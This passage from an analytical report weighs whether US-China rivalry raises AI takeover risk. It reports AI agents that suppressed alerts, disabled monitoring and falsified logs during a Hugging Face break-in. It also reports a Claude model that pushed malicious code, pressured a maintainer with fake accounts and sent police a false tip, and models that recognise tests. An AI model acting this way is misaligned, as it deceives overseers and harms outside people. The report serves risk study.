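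State attorneys general soon gave developers another reason to be careful about what they publish. A coalition of them demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General, and Alabama issued a subpoena on August 24 (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California sued on November 16. The state calls the company a "public nuisance" and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up the profits from the risky ones (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). It argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face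 hack*, 2026).

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that METR could only ask for. But California's complaint cites OpenAI's own admission that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, so other developers may conclude that what they disclose can be used against them in court. METR's staff admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators again, and that this affected some of their wording. If developers disclose less in 2027, the reason could as plausibly be fear of lawsuits as fear of competitors.

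### Two incidents involving Claude

In a July test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says this did no harm. METR's report of August 26 links to the institute's account, so the institute disclosed the incident in less than two months.

This investigation was much easier because the outsider was running the test. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute describes replaying the scenario with changes. Telling the model that its target was a real, uninvolved person did not make it attack less often. METR could not run such experiments on the main model in the OpenAI case because OpenAI had locked it away. That was a sensible precaution, but containing a dangerous model can make it harder to understand.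 Anthropic published its own assessment in October and called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". A British agency and an American company thus both examined the same failure and published their findings. No Chinese developer and American agency are known to have done this, nor have any American developer and Chinese agency.

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed a wider set of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one July case a small Claude model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting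 the incident "unacceptable".

Anthropic and OpenAI compete closely, yet both disclosed facts that damaged them, which counts somewhat against the idea that commercial rivalry leads to silence. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could not have discovered these incidents, because a company gives up much more by reporting a failure that left no trace outside its own computers. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, so OpenAI could not have expected to keep its involvement secret for long.

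Nobody can count the incidents that companies kept to themselves. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies before the break-in. METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. With such logs, researchers could check whether a developer reports fewer of its failures, or reports them later, when a competitor is close.

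### The strike on a school in Minab

No publicly known AI incident has occurred during a crisis between major powers. The United States and China were in a dispute over technology in the summer of 2026, but not in a military standoff. The closest case is the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on February 28. Iran is not a leading AI power, and the AI involved helped choose targets and did not escape human control. The war still shows how a government behaves when an enemy could exploit its mistakes.

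At a hearing on September 16, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions, because AI shortens the time people have to intervene. According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), the concern extends beyond autonomous weapons.

The most serious case is the strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war. A UN fact-finding mission says two American cruise missiles killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

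Accounts of AI's role changed over the following months. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that the strike was probably an ordinary human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people and their outdated information. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached those who needed it. Three sources told CNN that officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), those warnings appeared in the targeting software.

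By October, Bloomberg had published a fuller account, summarised by EconoTimes, from people involved in the military's review. Military records still listed the school as a site of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, then included the school in its recommended targets. The software had cut the time needed to propose targets from hours to minutes, and some officers trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the site.

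Together, the accounts suggest that people made the original error and that software put it on a target list before anyone checked it. A slower process might have failed too, because a reviewer with the same old record would have had little reason to doubt it. Nobody has presented evidence that an AI pursued aims of its own. Minab is therefore a case of weak human review, which a scale of delegation is meant to detect, and it provides almost no evidence about how often military AI is misaligned.

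The investigation is more informative about rivalry. President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike, but The Intercept (2026) reported that the US military would not endorse that claim. By March 11 a preliminary military assessment had found the United States at fault, and a formal investigation followed (Michigan Public, 2026). Members of Congress say the general in charge submitted a first version in April, and that Central Command, which ran the war, has held it since (Egypt Independent). After 120 days, the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted that the military had had evidence almost from the start. On October 23, nearly eight months after the strike, the Pentagon still had no release date, and Bloomberg's sources said officials wanted to wait until after the midterm elections.

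Domestic politics and the choices of the people in charge may explain more of this delay than wartime fear of an enemy does. The United States was also at war in October 2015, when an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The commander there still acknowledged the mistake within days, and the Pentagon published a long redacted report in under seven months. The reported interest in the election date also fits this explanation.

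Central Command responded internally by tightening its targeting procedures and beginning to use more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A military can thus react to an error in an AI-assisted process by using AI for more of that process. This may be the right decision if the software catches outdated records better than tired officers do, but it also gives AI more influence over what commanders believe.

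### False alarms, Chernobyl and unanswered calls

The facts of several older crises eventually came out, so we can ask what rivalry did to them.

On November 9, 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had entered the live system. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles, but fighters had already taken off. The press soon reported the alarm, and within a week the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain about the danger. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings, and bomber crews started their engines. Two senators published an investigation that year, and the military set up a separate testing site so that exercises would not run on the live system.

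Rivalry made these alarms dangerous, because both countries kept forces ready to launch at short notice. It also helped expose the error, because fear of a Soviet attack had led the United States to build several independent kinds of sensor. But rivalry does not explain how open a government is afterwards. Under the same rivalry, the Soviet Union kept its own false alarm of September 1983 secret until the 1990s.

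The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on April 26, 1986. Moscow announced the accident on the evening of April 28, after detectors at a Swedish power station picked up the fallout and Sweden asked for an explanation. Fear of Western propaganda probably added to the delay, and Mikhail Gorbachev later accused Western governments and media of exploiting the disaster. However, Soviet officials would probably have said little even without a rival, since they also kept the facts from their own citizens, including those who marched in May Day parades in Kyiv.

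After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the United States offered help. Moscow declined official aid but allowed an American bone-marrow specialist to treat the victims. At a meeting in Vienna in August, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts a detailed account of the accident. In September governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and both superpowers signed it. The convention requires a state to tell others promptly if an accident may spread significant radiation across borders, but it leaves the reporting of accidents with nuclear weapons, the technology at the centre of the superpowers' rivalry, to each state's discretion.

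The record between the United States and China is worse. When an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan on April 1, 2001, killing the Chinese pilot, Chinese officials reportedly took about 12 hours to respond to the American embassy. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days and kept the plane, with its secret equipment, for three months. Each government blamed the other's pilot. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart, even though the countries had set up a telephone link between their defence ministries in 2008 for such incidents.

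| Case | Effect of rivalry on the truth | Rules that followed |
|---|---|---|
| False US warnings, 1979–1980 | Hastened it inside the military, by paying for independent sensors | A separate testing site |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Probably delayed it, though domestic secrecy did more | A notification treaty within five months |
| Collision near Hainan, 2001 | Delayed contact and left two conflicting accounts | A defence telephone link in 2008, rules for encounters in 2014 |
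| Balloon, 2023 | Cut off direct explanation between the militaries | An agreement that November to resume high-level military talks |

Rivals often improved the rules after a scare, which supports the argument that shared fear leads to restraint. But the improvements took months or years, and they did not guarantee that anyone would use the rules. In 2023 the telephone link worked, but the minister chose not to answer. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing promised in September 2026 could fail in the same way.

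### Why an AI incident is harder to read

The officers in 1979 had to find out whether missiles were in the air. After an AI incident, a government has to find out what happened and also whether anyone intended it. For several days in July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not who controlled them or what their goal was, and it had already reported the attack to the police as a crime. If the victim had been a Chinese port or power company during a standoff over Taiwan, Beijing would have had those nine days to decide whether the United States had started a war.

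If a country's AI attacks a rival by accident, saying so would not help much, because a deliberate attacker would say the same. In a hypothetical case, Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an attack by American AI agents was an accident. It expects a government whose AI really had escaped to say so 90 percent of the time, and one that attacked on purpose to claim an accident 80 percent of the time. The claim would therefore raise Beijing's estimate only to about 33 percent. Washington could instead offer to open the developer's records to Chinese experts. If Beijing expected such an offer in 50 percent of real accidents but only 5 percent of deliberate attacks, the offer would raise its estimate from 30 to 81 percent. Governments are least willing to make this offer in a crisis, because the records would also show how the developer's models work and how well it defends its computers.

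The records may not be reliable either. An AI system may write the logs that investigators rely on and, unlike a Swedish radiation detector, may have a stake in what they show. METR found that agents had falsified some entries in roughly 7 percent of the records it examined. All the cases it saw were small tests and easy to spot, but it could not rule out that agents had altered other logs undetected.

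METR's team also had far too much material to read, so it gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the break-in. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have caught them. Two governments in a crisis would have less time than METR and less trust in each other, and each might rely on its own AI to interpret the evidence. If those AIs had similar faults, they could mislead both governments.

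AI incidents also leave less evidence abroad than nuclear accidents do. No foreign government could have detected the signs that OpenAI saw in May and June, whereas fallout drifted across borders whether or not Moscow admitted anything. It is also harder to tell when an AI incident is over. A false alarm caused by a broken chip ends when somebody finds the chip, but a government that reports an AI under control may be wrong, as OpenAI's discovery of another running version on July 29 suggests. To accept such a report, a rival would have to believe both that the attack was an accident and that it is over.

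### What to watch for in a crisis

If an AI incident does coincide with a crisis between the United States and China, these responses would be the most informative:

| Response | Points to rivalry raising the risk | Points to rivalry lowering the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | The state with the incident tells allies but not its rival | It warns the rival before the rival has found out |
| Evidence | It gives assurances only | It opens records or lets the rival's experts check |
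| Stopping | It keeps the system running because the rival has not stopped its own | Both sides suspend similar systems until they know the cause |
| The rival's reaction | It moves forces, steals the model or blocks the response | It shares what it has detected, or holds its forces back |

If the rival government says nothing, it may be declining to exploit the other's trouble, or it may be withholding something it knows about the escaped system. Observers could tell which only from later records.

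Each response to an AI incident needs to be compared with another. Governments are slow to admit failures even in quiet times, so a nine-day delay during a crisis means little by itself. It would mean more if the same government had reported a similar incident to the same rival in two days the year before. Responses to allies and rivals can also be compared. If the United States warned Britain after one day and China after nine, rivalry would be a likely cause of the difference, though easier communication with an ally would explain some of it.

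Concealment of an AI incident is only weak evidence that rivalry raises the overall risk of AI takeover, because concealment is likely even if rivalry lowers that risk. If its probability is 80 percent when rivalry raises the risk and 65 percent when rivalry lowers it, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2. A detailed warning that a government volunteers during a military standoff is much rarer. If its probability is 5 percent when rivalry raises the risk and 20 percent when rivalry lowers it, the ratio is 0.25, and one such warning would outweigh six independent cases of concealment. The warning would also be easier to observe, since the rival receiving it would know of it immediately, while successful concealment may stay hidden for years.

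## Whether the sign can be learned in time

Evidence about whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk of AI takeover is useful only while people can still act on it. A takeover may happen before anyone has the answer. AI may also become so capable that it does almost all the research on its successors and already has either safe or dangerous aims, so how careful people are no longer affects the risk. Or the rivals may have committed themselves too deeply to change course. A government that has rebuilt its armed forces around AI, and believes its opponent has done the same, could learn that rivalry is dangerous and still see no safe way to stop. Such commitment would be hard to notice in time because it grows through budgets, contracts and promises to allies, none of which looks irreversible.

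### How many observations it takes

Suppose someone starts at even odds and wants to be 95 percent confident of the sign, which means odds of 19 to 1. If each independent observation has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, they need eight, which give odds of 26 to 1. If the ratio is 3, they need three, which give 27 to 1. If two informative episodes happen each year, such as a surprise release by a competitor or an AI incident during a crisis, eight observations take four years and three take a year and a half.

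This assumes that every observation points the same way. Suppose an observation has a 60 percent chance of appearing if rivalry raises the risk and a 40 percent chance if rivalry lowers it, a ratio of 1.5. Even if rivalry raises the risk, the observation will fail to appear four times in ten on average, and each failure cancels one appearance. Ten episodes then give an average net gain of only two, and a net gain of eight takes 40 episodes on average.

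| Likelihood ratio | Episodes needed if all agree | Average number if some point the other way |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17 (8.5 years) | 187 (94 years) |
| 1.5 | 8 (4 years) | 40 (20 years) |
| 3 | 3 (1.5 years) | 6 (3 years) |

Common observations, such as a government concealing an incident, probably have ratios closer to 1.2 than to 3.

Observations are also rarely independent. The same few companies, officials and journalists are behind most of them, so one cautious chief executive could account for several. If each of n observations has a correlation of ρ with every other, together they carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

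n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Eight observations with a correlation of 0.5 count as 8/4.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. If each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and all eight agree, they raise confidence from 50 to 67 percent, compared with 96 percent if they were independent. Adding more observations with the same correlation hardly helps, because the total never counts as more than 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5 that limit is two, and confidence can't rise above 69 percent. At a correlation of 0.1, 36 observations count as eight independent ones.

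### How much time there may be

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on how fast AI research is speeding up inside a leading company. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

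Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Commercial rivalry is therefore already making it harder for outsiders to estimate how much time they have.

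Some forecasters have extrapolated from these figures. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this extrapolation naive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who expects Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and thinks near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human help.) Researchers in the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite expected slower progress, with only 40 percent seeing at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043.

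These forecasts are about different events, and the people making them have recently been wrong. Mowshowitz points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration. Future errors could be in the other direction, so it is safer to treat the deadline as a probability. Suppose that, as long as there is still time to act, there is an even chance of it running out within the next two years. The chance of still having time is then 59 percent after a year and a half, 25 percent after four years, and 0.1 percent after 20 years.

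If AI progress speeds up, companies may release models more often, which would give researchers more testing windows to compare, but summits, military budgets and international crises would not come any faster. If the pace doubled, four years would cover as much progress as eight did before, so the first of eight observations would concern much weaker systems than the last.

### Why waiting makes an agreement harder to check

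A pause agreed between the United States and China would be the most direct way to gain time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long such a pause could hold. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop capability research, but their stocks of chips keep growing. A follower that secretly resumed research at the start of the pause would need 12 months to catch up. If it waited two years, it would have far more computing power and need less than six months, although the visible gap would not have changed.

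In Gan's example, a country gets 2.5 from complying, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 from one that the other side detects in time, because the race then resumes. A country does better by cheating unless the chance of timely detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32 percent. The less time the follower needs to catch up, the harder inspectors have to look to reach 32 percent. Each country gains 1.5 from avoiding the race and won't spend more than that on monitoring, which is enough for at most 0.056 detections per month.

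| Months into the pause | Months a secret program needs to catch up | Detections per month needed to deter it | Can the pause hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The pause stops being sustainable after 18.9 months. At two informative episodes a year, researchers could observe three in that time, which is enough only if each has a ratio of 3 and all three point in the same direction. The episodes would also be less informative than usual, because a pause suspends much of the racing that researchers want to study.

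Gan chose the payoffs for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of them. Halving the cost of monitoring would sustain the pause until month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the pause from starting. His result also depends on how dangerous racing is. If a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, as in the scenario behind his model, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart the race, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower. Safety research done during the pause makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, but the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

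These dates count from the start of a pause, so they don't directly show what happens if governments wait for evidence before negotiating. But the model gives a reason to expect that waiting would make an agreement harder to reach. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the first day, which is too fast for any agreement at Gan's assumed monitoring cost. If the follower builds data centres faster than the leader while the two governments study the question, an agreement that is possible today may not be possible later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also warns that better algorithms could let a country train a dangerous model with fewer chips, and that distributed training could spread the work over many sites that are harder to find.

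### Why the evidence is hard to interpret

Researchers have only one world to observe, so they have to compare companies, countries or periods. Rivalry and AI capability rise together over time, which makes their effects hard to separate. If the correlation between the two is 0.9, the variance of an estimate of rivalry's separate effect is 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times as large as it would be if they were uncorrelated, so researchers would need about five times as many observations to be equally sure.

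The sign may also change as AI advances. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. Suppose rivalry raises the danger in the first 15 months by 20 percent, because companies cut testing, and lowers the danger in the last three by 20 percent, because governments begin to deter reckless projects. The early effect adds 5 percent to the total danger and the late one removes 15, so rivalry lowers the total by 10 percent. Someone who had watched only the first 15 months would be confident, wrongly, that rivalry raises the danger. The sign could also change in the other direction, if companies can pause briefly now without losing the race but can't once a single week might decide it.

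In Fudenberg and Koh's example, rivalry could affect restraint only at hazards between 5 and 10 percent a year. A study of a period when leaders put the hazard at 2 percent would find no effect, and that finding would not carry over to a more dangerous period.

### Models that recognise tests

Testing the models themselves may not get around these problems, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If competition makes developers careless, models built under heavier pressure should misbehave more often in safety tests, but a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96 percent of runs of one test, though it did not necessarily act on that possibility. *Evidence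 & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an automated judge linked the model's internal signs of recognising a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. The essay criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much recognition changed the behaviour, or in which direction.

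Models that recognise tests and behave well in them could mislead a study of rivalry. Suppose models from developers under heavy pressure misbehave in 10 percent of real tasks, and models from other developers in 5 percent. If all of them recognise nine tests in ten and behave well in those, they will misbehave in only 1 percent and 0.5 percent of tests. To detect that difference reliably, researchers would need about 4,700 tests per group, instead of the 430 they would need if the models never recognised a test. If competition also makes models better at recognising tests, the result can reverse. With recognition rates of 95 percent under heavy pressure and 80 percent elsewhere, the more dangerous models misbehave in 0.5 percent of tests and the safer ones in 1 percent.

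Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the real people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is much weaker evidence of alignment. This is a reason to rely more on indicators of what people do, such as the length of a testing window or the delay before a warning, which do not depend on whether a model recognises a test.

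### Whether survival biases the record

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. In 2010, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called histories that nobody could survive to observe the "anthropic shadow" and argued that such histories make the historical record understate the risk of events that could end humanity. If the argument is right, the absence of an AI takeover so far gives no reason to think the risk is low.

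The argument uses a simple model, an early version of which appears in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). In each period a disaster strikes with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. Suppose P is 50 percent and Q is 10 percent. A period brings no disaster with probability 0.5 and a survivable one with probability 0.05, so survivors should expect to find disasters in 0.05/0.55, or about 9 percent, of past periods. The true rate is 5.5 times the rate survivors observe.

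Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this calculation but denies that survivors should multiply the rate they observe by 5.5. Their survival is itself evidence, because it would be very unlikely if disasters were frequent. He argues that the two effects cancel out. Ten periods with a single disaster, which humanity survived, are enough to check this for two possible values of P:

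| | If P is 10% | If P is 50% | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives ten periods | 38.9% | 0.25% | 154 to 1 for 10% |
| Exactly one disaster, given survival | 9.9% | 38.6% | 3.9 to 1 for 50% |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.098% | 40 to 1 for 10% |

The possibility of extinction has made no difference to the odds. Someone who flipped a coin ten times and saw one head would also get odds of 40 to 1 that the chance of heads is 10 percent rather than 50.

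Thomas supports this by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth's history from safety. Unlike a survivor on Earth, she could have discovered that humanity had died out. But the two have the same information about disasters, so they should reach the same estimate of how often disasters happen. The survivor also knows that he is the one on Earth, but this is equally probable whatever the rate of disasters, so it should not change his estimate.

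Thomas acknowledges that the reply is weakest for people who begin without knowing who they are, because the number of people in each possible history could affect their probabilities. He answers that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on such a strange starting point, though he expects others to dispute this. His answer is persuasive, since otherwise even judging the odds of a coin flip would require a theory of how many people its result might bring into existence.

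The dispute over whether survival is evidence matters little for the sign of rivalry's effect. Suppose the total risk of takeover up to now was 2 percent if rivalry raises it and 1 percent if rivalry lowers it. On Thomas's view, survival has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99, so it barely changes the odds. If survival is not evidence, the ratio is exactly 1. A takeover might also leave survivors, who would observe it but could no longer use what they had learned.

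Choosing historical cases by their outcome is a more serious problem. Thomas describes a man who seeks out centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notices that none of them has died of a heart attack. He learns nothing about the diet from this, because he selected people who had survived. A historian who studies only rivalries that ended without a catastrophic war, and finds restraint in them, makes the same mistake. A better method is to list every pair of great powers that were in an arms race during some period before looking at how each race ended.

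### What could speed up learning

Thresholds fixed in advance can reduce the time researchers lose arguing about what an observation means. Anthropic's safety policy has such a threshold for automated AI research. Cotra explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI plausibly explains the increase. She concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current models.

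The case also shows that a threshold can leave much room for dispute. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models were low as of July 15, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Applying the word "expects" takes judgement, and most of the relevant data are private. A useful threshold for rivalry would name a public measure, a number and a date. For example, researchers could commit in January 2027 to a likelihood ratio of 1.5 if testing windows shrink by at least a quarter after surprise releases during the year, and to a ratio below one if they don't.

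Near-miss reporting would provide more observations. If developers logged every case in which an AI exceeded its permissions and a person or monitor stopped it, researchers might have 20 informative episodes a year instead of two. But if those episodes have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, all 20 provide slightly less information than two independent ones. Reports from ten developers in several countries would be much more informative than a longer list from one company. The logs would also have to record how close the nearest competitor was at the time, or researchers could use them only to measure how dangerous AI is, not how rivalry changes the danger.

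Sudden changes in rivalry are especially informative when AI capability stays the same. The American visit to Taiwan that led China to cancel maritime talks in August 2022 had nothing to do with AI. A similar dispute could worsen relations within days, while AI models stayed as capable as before. Researchers could then compare how much safety information the United States exchanged with China and with Britain in the months before and after the dispute. This comparison would avoid most of the correlation between rivalry and capability, though the dispute might also affect exchange in other ways, such as by occupying the officials who would normally take part.

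Forecasts conditional on rivalry would not require waiting for events. Forecasters could estimate the probability of takeover by 2035 if the United States and China reach a binding agreement on AI, and again if they don't. The difference between the two estimates can have the opposite sign from the agreement's effect. Suppose AI is equally likely to be obviously dangerous, with a 20 percent risk of takeover, or apparently safe, with a 5 percent risk. An agreement cuts either risk by a quarter, and governments sign one in 60 percent of the dangerous cases and 20 percent of the others. The risk is then about 12 percent with an agreement and 10 percent without, even though the agreement lowers the risk in both cases. Forecasters could reduce this problem by making separate estimates for each level of danger, or by conditioning on an event decided almost by chance, such as a narrow Senate vote.

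Gan's simulations give probabilities of catastrophe conditional on whether countries pause, though these are not forecasters' estimates. The probability is 80 percent if both countries race, 29 percent if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27 percent if both do. If both pause for 24 months, it is 7 percent on the assumption that the first country to complete its AI also ends the danger from the other country's, and 79 percent on the assumption that the second country carries on. Forecasters would need to state which they assume, because it could matter more than anything else they are asked.

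### Acting before the answer is in

Whether to act now depends on the chance of learning the sign in time and how much good that knowledge could still do. Suppose a policy that reduces rivalry removes 2 percentage points of takeover risk if rivalry raises the risk, and adds 2 points if rivalry lowers it. Someone who waits has a 25 percent chance of learning the sign in time, as in the four-year example, and by then the policy can deliver only half its benefit. Waiting therefore removes an expected 0.25 points if rivalry raises the risk, and none if rivalry lowers it. A third option is a measure that removes 0.5 points in either case.

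| Option | If rivalry raises the risk | If rivalry lowers the risk | Average at 50% confidence that it raises the risk | Average at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce rivalry now | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Wait, then reduce it if the evidence supports this | 0.25 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Take a measure that helps either way | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The figures are percentage points of risk removed. Reducing rivalry now is better than waiting if confidence that rivalry raises the risk is above 53 percent, far below the 95 percent a scientist might ask for. If an answer were certain to come within four years, the required confidence would rise to 67 percent. If the answer would come immediately, waiting for it would always be at least as good as reducing rivalry now.

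A government needs even less confidence to adopt a policy it can reverse. If it could undo a mistake quickly enough to limit the harm to 0.5 points, acting would be better than waiting at any confidence above 22 percent. A two-year agreement with a review date is therefore easier to justify than a permanent one. The same reasoning applies to people who want more rivalry because they believe it lowers the risk, but a government may find it harder to reverse an arms build-up than to let an agreement expire.

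Measures that help either way can accompany any of these choices:

| Measure | Benefit if rivalry raises the risk | Benefit if rivalry lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Methods for inspecting chips and data centres | Rivals can check that limits hold | Rivals can see which projects to deter |
| Incident logs and a tested warning channel | Fewer false alarms and less concealment | Outsiders can help sooner |
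| More safety research in both countries | Less danger while they race | Less danger while they hold back |
| Better protection of model weights | Fewer stolen copies in careless hands | Fewer chances for an AI to copy itself out |

Inspection methods are the most urgent of these because they take a long time to develop. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that, with enough preparation, checking an AI treaty would be no harder than problems nuclear arms control has already overcome. He recommends developing secure and affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing secrets, and building an incomplete inspection system whose gaps governments could close quickly once they wanted an agreement. Governments can take both steps before they know whether rivalry raises or lowers the risk of AI takeover.

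Even these measures can backfire. Inspections may reveal military secrets, a risk that Gan leaves out of his model. Delaney notes that very strong protection of model weights would make deterrence by sabotage harder. Safety research has the fewest drawbacks, as long as it does not mainly produce more capable models. In Gan's example, a verified commitment by both countries to do equal amounts of safety research also lengthens a pause from 18.9 to 25.5 months.

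Safety rules that bind only one country belong on the list only after their design has been examined. Gan simulates a rule that caps the leader's monthly risk while the follower races. The rule lowers the probability of a catastrophe from the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the global probability from 80 to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late in the takeoff, when AI is most dangerous, and lets a less careful follower catch up. Another rule has the leader devote 5 percent of its computing power to capability research and 25 percent to safety throughout the takeoff. This spreads the delay more evenly and reduces the global probability to 41 percent.
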